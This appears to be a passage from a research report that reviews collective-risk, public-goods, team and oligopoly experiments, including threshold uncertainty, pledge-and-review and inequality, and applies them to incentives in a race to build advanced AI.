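### How a target changes the incentives

Suppose that the other five players contribute €20 each, or €100 in total. The sixth player can then expect to take home these amounts:

| Risk of losing everything | After contributing €20 | After contributing nothing |
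|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 on average |
| 50% | €20 | €20 on average |
| 10% | €20 | €36 on average |

Unlike in an ordinary public-goods game, a selfish player facing a 90 percent risk of loss earns €16 more on average by contributing, as long as the others do their part. If they don't, a player who contributes €20 keeps €2 on average, instead of the €4 they would keep by contributing nothing. Everyone contributing nothing is therefore also an equilibrium, and the players' main problem is trusting each other enough to reach the better one.

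At a 10 percent risk, the whole group does better by taking the risk, since players who contribute nothing keep €36 on average. Missing the target was therefore not a harmful failure to cooperate. At 50 percent, both choices are worth €20 on average, but a cautious player would prefer the certain €20.

The failures at 90 percent risk are harder to explain. If the others will either give exactly €100 or fall too far short for one player to make up the difference, that player should contribute €20 even if the chance that they give €100 is only one in nine. But the players also have to settle how much each of them pays. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that any division of the €120 is an equilibrium if nobody pays more than €40 times the risk, which is €36 at 90 percent. A player can therefore hold back in the hope that the others will pay extra to avoid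 losing everything, and whoever gives less earns more on average whether or not the group succeeds. If several players try this, the group may miss the target.

A target also suggests an obvious fair share, which players might contribute without considering the risk. Huynh and colleagues had five commercial AI models play the same game against copies of themselves. Four gave roughly the fair share at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk and giving could only cost them money. Reaching the target therefore does not by itself show that the threat worked. The human results are more convincing because success depended on the risk.

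The threat must also be one that contributions can avert. In *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues tested a danger from outside the game in large groups that played once, and found no effect on contributions.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested what happens when players know only a range for the required amount. Barrett and Dannenberg had already found in 2012 that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation, but wide uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse.

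The 500 students in this comparison played once for real money, in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips, paying €0.10 each for the first ten and €1 each for the rest. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was either 150 chips or a number that a computer drew at random from a range centred on 150 after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

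One more expensive chip costs its contributor €0.95, after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, that chip saves the contributor €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one in 20, which is worth €0.75. A selfish player is then €0.20 better off withholding it. Contributing enough to be safe can be an equilibrium only if:

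**loss ÷ width of the range ≥ net cost of one more chip**

With a loss of €15 and a net cost of €0.95, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Behaviour changed sharply on either side of that line:

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its contributor | Average group contribution | Groups that were certainly safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the deciding chip | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
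| 145–155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. In the 140–160 version, no group reached even 140 chips, so disaster was certain. If everyone in those groups had given 16 chips, each player would have finished €16 better off than if nobody had given any.

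The same reasoning explains why uncertainty about the size of the loss does little harm to cooperation. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a €0.95 chip that decides whether the group avoids it still prevents a loss of at least €10, so nobody gains by withholding that chip.

Players' pledges gave no sign that contributions would fall. The average pledge rose from 14.7 chips when the threshold was known to 15.8 with the widest range of possible thresholds, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7.

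### Longer games and a larger sample

Players who decide only once cannot respond to what the others do. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore ran a ten-round version with 240 people at an Australian university, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The rules were close to Milinski's, but a group that missed the threshold always lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Nine of ten groups contributed $120 when they knew that was the threshold, compared with three of ten when the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240.

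But the groups facing uncertainty still cooperated, contributing an average of $101, compared with $119 in the groups that knew the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that about $107 would have been best for the group, because beyond that point extra safety was worth less than it cost. Selfish players would have given only about $11. The uncertainty made disaster more likely mainly because guaranteeing safety was too expensive, whereas in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperation broke down.

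Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. With a range of $84 to $156, four of ten groups contributed at least $120. With a range of $108 to $132, seven of ten did. The difference between this result and the three groups without a warning could have been due to chance.

In a larger experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same researchers recruited 750 adults online and put them in groups of five with 40 tokens each. These are the results for groups that received no warning:

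| Threshold, out of 200 tokens | Groups that contributed at least the average threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 50–150 | 80% |
| 150 | 64% |
| 100–200 | 28% |

Uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions at the lower threshold. More than a third of groups failed to reach the higher threshold even though they knew exactly how much they had to contribute.

When the threshold is high, one determined free-rider can make it pointless for the others to continue contributing. If one of five players gives nothing, the other four can still reach a threshold of 100 tokens by giving 25 each, which leaves each of them with 15. To reach 150, they would have to give 37.5 each and keep 2.5, less than the 4 tokens each would have left if they contributed nothing and the group failed.

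Hurlstone and colleagues also told some groups halfway through that the threshold was about 150 tokens rather than about 100. These groups contributed much more from then on, but even when the new range was as narrow as 145 to 155, only 36 percent of groups reached 150.

### Can reviews make pledges more reliable?

Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own climate pledges and have their progress reviewed. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a similar process with 195 students in groups of five.

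The threshold was between 50 and 100 chips, and missing it cost each player €20. Within that range, an expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €0.45 to its contributor, so selfish players had no reason to buy one. Players set a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In some groups, they also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6. The grades did not affect earnings.

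Reviews, in which players were graded, raised targets and pledges more reliably than they raised contributions. Grading players after their pledges, or between the two contribution stages, did not significantly change how much they contributed. When players were graded at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher and the average probability of catastrophe was 62 percent instead of 84 percent, but with only ten groups in each version, this could have been chance. Nobody could contribute after receiving these grades, so any effect must have come from players expecting to be graded.

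Every group that contributed a lot had made high pledges, but many groups with high pledges contributed little. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages about how things were going improved results in a collective-risk game by helping cooperative players persist when the group fell behind, while committed free-riders ignored them.

### Unequal wealth and early leadership

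Players find it harder to agree on a fair share when some have more money. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, gave 240 students Milinski's game with a 50 percent risk, but had a computer set the contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 from each player per round. In unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the others, leaving three poor players with €28 each and three rich players with €40 each. In some groups, players could also announce how much they planned to give, before the fourth round and again after the seventh.

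| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The samples are too small to be sure about any of these differences, including the increase from two successful groups to six.

The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, perhaps because their first contributions were compulsory. After each player had put in €6, contributing nothing more would leave them with €17 on average, while reaching the target through equal contributions would leave them with €20.

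In the unequal groups, if everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14. If nobody gave anything more, the rich could expect to finish with €20 and the poor with €14. Sharing the remaining cost equally therefore benefited only the rich, who would have to give more than an equal share for the poor to gain too.

In successful groups, rich and poor players each contributed about €20 over the whole game. In failing groups, the poor gave €18.17 on average and the rich €12.83. The difference appeared early. In the first round they controlled, rich players gave €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. This early giving may have encouraged the others, but the experiment didn't assign leaders at random, so the successful groups may have had more cooperative members to begin with.

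Wealth can also let players protect only themselves. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 7,504 students. Each group had two players with 120 units and two with 80. They could avoid losing everything by jointly paying 160 units for public protection, or by each paying 60 units for private protection. A group would finish with 240 units if it used only public protection, and with 160 if it used only private protection.

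About 61 percent of groups paid for public protection, but the average group finished with only 86 units. Many players paid for both public and private protection, and in 80 percent of the groups that achieved public protection, at least one member had bought private protection. Among rich players, 62 percent bought private protection, compared with 32 percent of poor players. The rich bought it more often in all 34 countries, whether their wealth came from luck or from their score on a task. Poor players ended up with no protection more than twice as often as rich players. In every country, groups that contributed more to public protection in the first round were more likely to achieve it, which fits the earlier results on leadership.

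### When the danger itself is disputed

People who build and regulate advanced AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and which developments would make it likely. These disagreements weaken the threat's effect on cooperation in different ways.

When players disagree about the probability of the loss, each decides how much to give based on their own estimate. In Milinski's game, a selfish player who puts the risk at 90 percent would pay up to €36 to prevent the loss, while one who puts it at 10 percent would pay up to €4. Three players of each kind could just reach the €120 target, but only if the worried players gave up nearly everything they had. Two worried players and four doubters would pay at most €88, which is too little. Worried players also can't easily tell whether a doubter is sincere or is using doubt as an excuse to pay less.

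Living through a disaster may not settle such disagreements. A 2024 study by Vriens and colleagues, described in the entry *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* in FORRT's record of replications, compared behaviour in collective-risk experiments before and after Covid-19 arrived. Contributions, success rates and views on how much people should give mostly stayed the same.

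Not knowing where the threshold lies weakens the threat even among people who agree that it is real. In AI, the equivalent would be not knowing how capable a system can become, or how little safety work its developer can do, before disaster follows. Each developer can then tell itself that one more step probably won't cause the disaster. The experiments also gave players exact odds, which nobody has for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds of different thresholds, while others find no significant difference.

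The range of possible thresholds that Barrett and Dannenberg's players could tolerate was narrow, but it depends on the size of the loss. If missing the threshold had cost each player €95 instead of €15, contributing enough to be safe would have been an equilibrium even with a range 100 chips wide. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than anything an experimenter can impose, so it might deter selfish developers even if they were very unsure where the danger begins, but only if they believe the danger exists. A player who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the threshold exists would treat the €95 loss as €9.50, and would tolerate a range of only 10 chips.

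Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none. But Barrett and Dannenberg argue that where the danger doesn't deter free-riding by itself, agreements also need enforcement. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and uses trade restrictions to enforce its rules.

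## Do organisations behave like the individuals in these experiments?

Almost all the players described so far decided alone, and most were students playing for small sums. Firms and governments decide through boards, committees and ministries. Their representatives have more experience, control far more money, and answer to shareholders, voters or superiors. Any of these differences could change how willing they are to cooperate.

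### Groups facing other groups

Psychologists have often compared individuals with small groups in prisoner's dilemmas, where competing means defecting, and in similar games. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) combined 130 such comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* and found that groups facing other groups generally competed more than individuals facing individuals, a pattern known as the *discontinuity effect*.

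The usual explanations are fear and greed. Groups may distrust each other more than individuals do and defect to protect themselves, or they may be keener to gain at the other side's expense. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) lists several possible sources of greed. Members can back each other up in a selfish choice, avoid personal blame for it, or tell themselves they are only looking after their own side.

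The 2003 review contains some evidence for greed. The gap between groups and individuals was larger when the researchers made the opponent cooperate than when they made it reciprocate, and a group has little to fear from a cooperative opponent. The comparison also suggests that groups behave more like individuals when the other side responds in kind.

The gap was also larger when group members decided jointly, when the conflict of interest was severe, and when the two sides could talk freely. Talking could widen the gap without making groups more competitive, if it helps individuals more than it helps groups. Groups that distrust each other may give less weight to each other's promises.

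### Answering to one's own side

Representatives may also compete because they think their own side expects it. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) tested this with 236 women studying at the University of Southampton. Each talked for a minute over a video link to the person in the opposite cubicle, then played a single prisoner's dilemma against them.

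Some students played only for themselves. Others belonged to groups of three that would share their members' earnings. Within each set, some expected to discuss their decisions afterwards with the two other people on their side of the room, while the rest expected to leave separately without revealing what they had done. These are the shares who chose to compete:

| | Expected to discuss the decision | Decision stayed private |
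|---|---|---|
| Playing for themselves | 14% | 17% |
| Playing for a group | 50% | 26% |

Playing for a group made no significant difference when decisions were private, but a large one when players would have to face their teammates. In that condition, 55 percent of group members thought the others on their side wanted them to compete, compared with 14 percent of individuals. Among group members whose decisions were private, 50 percent thought so too, but this belief had no clear effect on what they did.

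A negotiator whose board or government clearly wants an agreement might therefore feel pressure to cooperate. Culture may matter too. Wildschut and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Michele Gelfand and Anu Realo in which accountability made negotiators more competitive if they placed little value on collectivism and more cooperative if they valued it highly.

Discussion within a group can also favour competition. In an earlier experiment that Wildschut and colleagues describe, members of three-person groups each made a private choice and then agreed on a joint one. Groups competed 91 percent of the time when two of the three members had wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48 percent of the time when two had wanted to cooperate.

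Suppose 60 percent of people prefer to cooperate and groups form at random. If the majority always decided, 65 percent of three-person groups would cooperate. If groups instead followed the pattern in that experiment, only about 45 percent would, even though people's initial preferences were the same.

### Winning and unequal power

Wildschut and Insko asked 398 students to choose once, without discussion, whether to cooperate or compete. In the basic version, cooperating cost a player 20 credits and gave the other player 40. Among students playing as individuals, 43 percent competed, compared with 69 percent of those who believed they were voting as members of a group of about ten. Group members also cared more about finishing ahead of the other side, which could explain why they competed more, but the researchers measured this wish rather than changing it.

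In other versions, one player had more power, either because their choice had more effect on the other's earnings or because they gained more by competing. Averaged over individuals and groups, stronger players competed 80 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for weaker players and 57 percent for players with equal power. Wildschut and Insko attribute this to greed, but a simpler explanation may be that the stronger player earned the same if both cooperated as if both competed, and so had nothing to gain from an agreement to cooperate.

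Van Lange and Bergmann (2026) combined decades of such research into a general theory in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*. They argue that two individuals find it easier to reciprocate, empathise and feel safe with each other than two groups do. Members of different groups often mistrust each other intuitively from the start and favour their own side. When each side sees the other doing this, the mistrust becomes distrust based on experience, which can turn into open conflict if one side's gain is the other's loss.

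This sequence could describe rival states, and perhaps firms, but the theory is meant to cover everything from sports fans to wars. In many of the experiments behind it, players also made only one decision or faced only one opponent, so they had little chance to learn that mutual competition was costing them money.

### Teams with time to learn

Economists have found a different pattern when teams play many repeated games. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) compared 58 two-person teams with 104 individuals at Ohio State University. Each side earned 105 points per round if both cooperated and 75 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it earned 5 and the other earned 175. After each round there was a 90 percent chance of another, well above the 70 percent minimum at which selfish players can sustain cooperation.

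Players faced a new opponent in each game, and most played around ten games or more. Teammates discussed their choices in a private chat, and each received the team's full earnings. Cooperation was rare in the early games, and slightly rarer among teams than individuals. But teams learned to cooperate faster, and in the later games they cooperated significantly more than individuals did.

The chats show that teams started by defecting because they were afraid the other side would defect. Later, many realised that mutual cooperation paid better and tried cooperating for a few rounds to see whether their opponents would follow. When teammates disagreed about changing course, they stuck with their current choice 87 percent of the time. This made cooperation more stable once it had begun, though it could also keep two teams defecting.

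Cooper and Kagel also tested pairs in which both people shared the earnings, but one made all the decisions and the other only watched. These pairs behaved much like individuals, so the difference came from discussing and deciding together.

John Kagel and Peter McGee had found a similar pattern in 2016, in prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round. Cooper and Kagel report that in the early rounds of a game, inexperienced teams in that experiment cooperated less than individuals, but experienced teams cooperated more. The experienced teams' greater cooperation therefore did not depend on uncertainty about when the game would end.

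Teams often work out faster than individuals how to earn the most. That makes them more likely to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but it can make them more likely to cooperate in a repeated game where cooperation earns more. This would reconcile much of the evidence from the two fields, although it doesn't explain why group members in Southampton competed so much more when they expected to face their teammates.

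Talking to the other side can remove the difference between teams and individuals. In *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel 2018), opponents could talk freely in prisoner's dilemmas with a known ending. Between 95 and 100 percent of both teams and individuals cooperated in the first round. They mostly talked about how much more they could earn by cooperating and said little about punishing defectors. If one side defected early, restoring cooperation usually required compensating the other.

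### Teams in public-goods games

The team experiments closest to this report's main example took place in Mannheim. In *Teams in a public goods experiment with punishment*, Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) formed groups of either four individuals or four teams, gave each individual or team 20 tokens, and set the MPCR at 0.4. Each team's three members decided by majority or unanimous agreement. They proposed numbers to each other through the computer but could not chat.

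An earlier report on the experiment, Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues (2013), in *Teams Punish Less*, gives the averages for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in tokens per round:

| Who decided | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Spent on punishing | Earnings without punishment | Earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 7.6 | 14.9 | 1.11 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
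| Teams, by majority | 9.0 | 15.0 | 0.59 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| Teams, unanimously | 9.8 | 16.2 | 0.53 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

The researchers had expected teams to contribute less than individuals, but the teams did not. The 2013 report concluded that teams contributed significantly more under either voting rule, but the published version claims only that unanimous teams contributed slightly more. The weaker claim is safer because there were only ten groups of each kind.

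Teams differed more clearly from individuals in punishment, spending about half as much on it. Teams that had to decide unanimously also punished generous contributors less often. Auerswald and colleagues suggest that the need to agree stops the most punitive member from setting the penalty. Teams therefore earned more with punishment than without, while individuals earned the same either way. But every group played the rounds with punishment last, so practice could explain part of the teams' improvement.

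Teams may lose this advantage when those they punish can retaliate. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, ran 15-round games with 336 students at the University of York, using the same endowment and MPCR. Teams again had three members, who chatted for a minute before each decision. Each member then submitted a number, and the computer used the middle one. After each round of punishment, those punished could retaliate.

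Punishment and retaliation had only modest effects on contributions and earnings, for both teams and individuals. Players in teams lost an average of 0.8 points a round to other teams' first punishments, while players in groups of individuals lost 1.4, but with only 10 to 12 groups of each kind, the difference could have been due to chance. Those who had punished low contributors suffered about as much retaliation as those who had punished generous contributors.

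Kamei and Tabero also had two people classify the teams' messages by motive. Even after a minute of discussion, teams usually punished low contributors out of anger or dissatisfaction rather than to encourage future cooperation, and they retaliated for emotional reasons too. However, these teams had no lawyers or formal procedures, and a company might take weeks to decide how to respond to a rival.

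### Executives, diplomats and higher stakes

Students in teams are still not executives, so a few researchers have run the same games with people who make important decisions for a living. Guillaume Fréchette reviewed such comparisons in 2015 and concluded that experiments with professionals and students mostly give the same broad picture of how well a theory works. Exact levels of cooperation can still differ between the two groups.

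Students may be unusually selfish. Michèle Belot, Raymond Duch and Luis Miller (2015) had students and other adults play several standard games. The students acted more selfishly than the other adults in the games that measured concern for others, including a public-goods game. The difference remained after accounting for age and other characteristics.

Ernst Fehr and John List (2004) compared students with chief executives in Costa Rica. In their game, one person could send money to another, the experimenters increased the amount, and the recipient chose how much to return. The executives sent more and returned more, so together they earned more than the students. Some senders could also threaten to fine recipients who returned too little. In both groups, recipients returned the least when the sender made this threat and the most when the sender could have made it but chose not to. Most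 students and executives made the threat anyway, though executives did so less often.

International negotiators may care more about fairness than models of bargaining usually assume. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or strategy. The leaders played the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. They were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and those with more experience made higher demands.

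A government might therefore reject an agreement that would benefit it if others would benefit more, much as three players in Amsterdam often refused to form an organisation that left the fourth free to benefit without paying. But these leaders were playing for their own winnings, and an official who must explain a decision to a ministry may act differently.

Higher stakes have had mixed effects. Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser (2008) raised the payments in a public-goods game in South Africa and found no significant change in contributions or punishment. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran ultimatum games in north-east India with sums ranging from a small amount to many months' income. Rejections of low offers nearly disappeared at the highest stakes, where rejecting even an unfair offer meant giving up a lot of money.

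In *Split or Steal?* (2012), Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. If both chose to split, they got half each. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. About 53 percent chose to split. Contestants were most willing to split the smaller jackpots, but as jackpots grew, the rate levelled off rather than falling towards zero.

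Those contestants had talked first, and millions of people were watching, so concern for their reputations may have kept some of them from stealing. They also lost nothing extra by cooperating alone, since a contestant whose opponent stole went home with nothing either way. A firm that holds back alone can lose its market, which makes cooperation riskier than it was on the show.

### When sellers cooperate against buyers

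Experiments on *oligopoly*, a market with only a few sellers, give players the role of firms. As in a public-goods game, each seller can restrain itself for the benefit of the others or take advantage of their restraint, but here buyers pay for the sellers' cooperation.

Suppose two firms can produce at no cost and the price is 60 minus their total output. The buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

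| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms hold back | 15 | 30 | 450 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Neither firm holds back | 20 | 20 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

In the second row, each firm earns as much as it can given the other's output. If both cut output to 15, their combined profit rises by 100 and buyers lose 350. But a firm that expects its rival to produce 15 can raise its own profit to about 506 by producing 22.5, so even a successful cartel has a free-rider problem.

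Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested how the number of sellers affects this kind of cooperation in *Two are few and four are many* (2004). They reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones in which two to five sellers repeatedly chose their output in the same market. Some pairs held back their output. Groups of three usually produced about as much as theory predicts for selfish firms. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced so much that prices fell close to cost.

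Selfishness alone would not produce so sharp a drop. In a market like the one in the example, permanent retaliation could deter a selfish firm from cheating if the chance of another round were at least 0.53 with two firms and 0.64 with five. The practical obstacles probably grow faster than this threshold. In a larger market, more sellers have to coordinate without talking, and a firm that increases its output to punish one cheat hurts all the others too.

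Later work suggests that collusion declines more gradually as sellers are added. Niklas Horstmann, Jan Krämer and Daniel Schnurr (2018) reviewed earlier experiments and ran two new ones, and concluded that collusion becomes harder with each seller added from two to four. Adding members often does no harm in public-goods games with a fixed MPCR, but adding a seller makes collusion harder because the new seller competes for the same buyers.

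Information affects sellers in oligopoly games much as it affects players in public-goods games. Lenka Fiala and Sigrid Suetens (2017) compared 71 studies of public goods with 18 of oligopoly. In both, people cooperated less when they could see what everyone earned, and tended to cooperate more when they could see what everyone chose. This similarity is good evidence that some findings carry over between the two kinds of game, even though the goals and the people who benefit differ.

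Talking makes larger cartels possible. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann had groups of two, four, six or eight sellers set prices with and without a chat. Communication raised profits at every size, but it helped medium-sized markets the most, because pairs could often keep prices high without it and the largest groups found cooperation difficult even with it. Sellers used the chat to agree on prices and settle disputes, and they kept colluding successfully after the experimenters switched it off.

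The sellers in such experiments are usually students too, but real firms have also kept agreements that no court would enforce. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year or two, while others survived much longer. Cheating sometimes destroyed them, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. Successful cartels developed ways to monitor their members and adjust the agreement.

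Researchers know most about the cartels that authorities caught, so these lifetimes may not be typical. The cases do show that organisations can cooperate for a long time even with committees, shareholders and large sums involved. They also show that cooperation between rivals is not always desirable. If AI developers met to agree on testing their models more thoroughly, outsiders could benefit, but the same meetings could help the developers agree on higher prices.

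### Does costly punishment happen in real life?

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), Francesco Guala accepts that people will pay to punish free-riders in the laboratory, but disputes that this willingness explains how people sustain cooperation in everyday life. In the anthropological and historical evidence he reviews, individuals seldom sacrifice much to punish free-riders. Small societies rely more on gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which require little sacrifice, or organise punishment so that nobody has to act alone.

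Defenders of the experiments reply that effective punishment should be rare, because people behave well to avoid it. Players in long games with punishment do cooperate while seldom fining anyone. Guala's side objects that supporters can then treat both the presence and the absence of punishment as evidence that it sustains cooperation. An experimenter can settle the matter by removing the option to punish and seeing whether cooperation falls, but researchers can rarely do that in a village or an industry.

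Defenders also point to the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central government. When a man behaves like a coward in battle, the community discusses whether he has done wrong, and men of his own age group may then beat him. The men who beat him are not necessarily the people his cowardice harmed. Among the Walbiri of Australia, the community appoints someone to carry out a punishment and others to protect that person from revenge.

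These examples show that people without a state can punish free-riders severely, but critics question how much the punishers sacrifice. In both societies, the community also decides on the punishment before anyone carries it out, so it is closer to an agreed sanction than to the punishment points that anonymous individuals buy on their own initiative.

In 2012, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis looked for individual punishment outside the laboratory. They had actors break rules of public behaviour in the main underground station in Athens, for example by dropping litter, and watched whether strangers objected. A minority did. This supports the laboratory finding that some people will confront a stranger for no personal gain, but it also suggests that doing so is rarely as easy as it is in an experiment, where every player is asked on screen how many points to assign.

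### Do games predict what people do?

People's choices in a laboratory may reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. The most encouraging evidence comes from groups that manage a real shared resource. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups of Bale Oromo herders who use and look after forests in Ethiopia. The researchers used contribution tables like those used in Zurich to identify conditional cooperators, then compared the results with the condition of each group's forest.

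More than a third of the herders were conditional cooperators, but the share varied widely between groups. Groups with more of them had healthier forests, measured by the number of promising young trees. Conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling for rule-breakers. This fits the view that they need some assurance that others will do their part, and that they will work to provide it.

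The researchers could not assign herders to groups at random, so a well-managed forest may also have made people more cooperative. The results of a similar study are harder to explain this way. In 2011, Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt compared Brazilian shrimp catchers' choices in a public-goods game with the holes they cut in their traps. Larger holes let more young shrimp escape, which helps preserve the stock for everyone. People who contributed more in the game tended to cut larger holes, after accounting for other differences between them.

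Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez were more pessimistic in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019). Their participants played several common games, including a public-goods game, and answered questions about their past behaviour. They also received requests for help or donations without knowing that these were part of the study. Choices in the games poorly explained both how participants responded to the requests and how they said they had behaved in the past. In the earlier studies that the paper reviews, most of the links between games and real behaviour were not statistically significant.

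People may not even be consistent across games. A 2012 study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who rejected unfair offers were not especially likely to cooperate in other games. This makes it doubtful that a single trait, such as fairness, explains everything these experiments measure.

The studies in Ethiopia and Brazil may have found stronger links because the game closely resembled a problem the players faced every working day. Forests and traps also reflect many decisions made over months or years, whereas a single decision to help a stranger can depend on whether the person is in a hurry.

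A game can also help researchers identify conditions under which more people cooperate, even if it doesn't predict which people will. To learn whether communication or monitoring makes firms more cooperative, researchers would need to compare firms that have it with similar firms that don't, and a student's choices in a dictator game would be of little use either way.

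## Does a race to build advanced AI have the payoffs of a public-goods game?

If advanced AI could cause a disaster that hurts every developer, safety is partly a public good for them. A developer that holds back pays the whole cost of doing so and gets only part of the benefit. The analogy with the laboratory game looks like this:

| Public-goods game | Race to build advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Contribution | Delay, or money, staff and computing power spent on safety instead of speed |
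| Cost to the contributor | Lost revenue and a smaller lead |
| Return to every member | A lower chance of disaster |
| Free-riding | Developing at full speed while others hold back |

### What would the MPCR measure?

In this analogy, the MPCR is the reduction in a developer's own expected loss for each dollar it gives up:

**MPCR = (fall in the chance of disaster × developer's loss in a disaster) ÷ cost of the contribution**

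Suppose three developers would each lose $50 billion in a disaster. One of them can lower the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points by accepting a delay that costs it $100 million. The delay reduces each developer's expected loss by $50 million, so the MPCR is 0.5 and the total return is 1.5, as in many public-goods experiments.

If the delay lowered the probability by 0.3 points, the MPCR would be 1.5, and the developer would gain by delaying no matter what the others did. If it lowered the probability by only 0.05 points, the three developers together would get back $75 million for the $100 million, so even a perfectly cooperative group would not delay.

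Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of something that has never happened. The size of the loss is unclear too. A company can't lose more than it is worth, but the people who run it might also count their own lives as part of the loss.

Slowing AI development could either reduce or increase the risk of harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI labs that choose how fast to develop. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs the period in which existing systems could cause harm. In Gan's model, delay would increase the risk if safety research made no progress in the meantime. The benefit of another month's delay falls by about four fifths if the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Gan chose both probabilities as illustrations.

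### When earnings depend on rank

In the standard game, a player's pay does not depend on who earns the most. In a race, the leader may take customers, investment or military power from the others. This makes cooperation harder, because a rival's restraint is also an opportunity to get ahead.

In a variant of the earlier two-player game, each player still has 20 tokens and the MPCR is still 0.75, but whoever contributes less wins a prize of 40 tokens. If both contribute the same amount, they split the prize.

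| | Without the prize | With the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each earns if both contribute | 30 | 50 |
| Each earns if neither contributes | 20 | 40 |
| A lone free-rider earns | 35 | 75 |
| A lone contributor earns | 15 | 15 |

Mutual cooperation is still worth 10 tokens to each player, but the gain from being the only free-rider rises from 5 tokens to 25. If the game repeats, selfish players can sustain cooperation only when the probability of another round is at least 0.71, up from 0.33.

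*Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) tested the effect of rank in the experiment designed to separate kindness from confusion. Over ten rounds, players contributed 44 percent of their tokens under the normal rules and 13 percent when their pay depended only on their rank. Players who saw their rank but received their normal earnings contributed 23 percent. Seeing the ranking therefore roughly halved contributions without changing anyone's monetary incentives, perhaps because it made the advantage of free-riding clearer or made people want to win.

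Real developers would all gain from avoiding a disaster, so they are not competing only for rank. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of AI races in which the degree of rivalry can vary. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that in this model a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0, firms don't mind who wins and have no reason to cut corners. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

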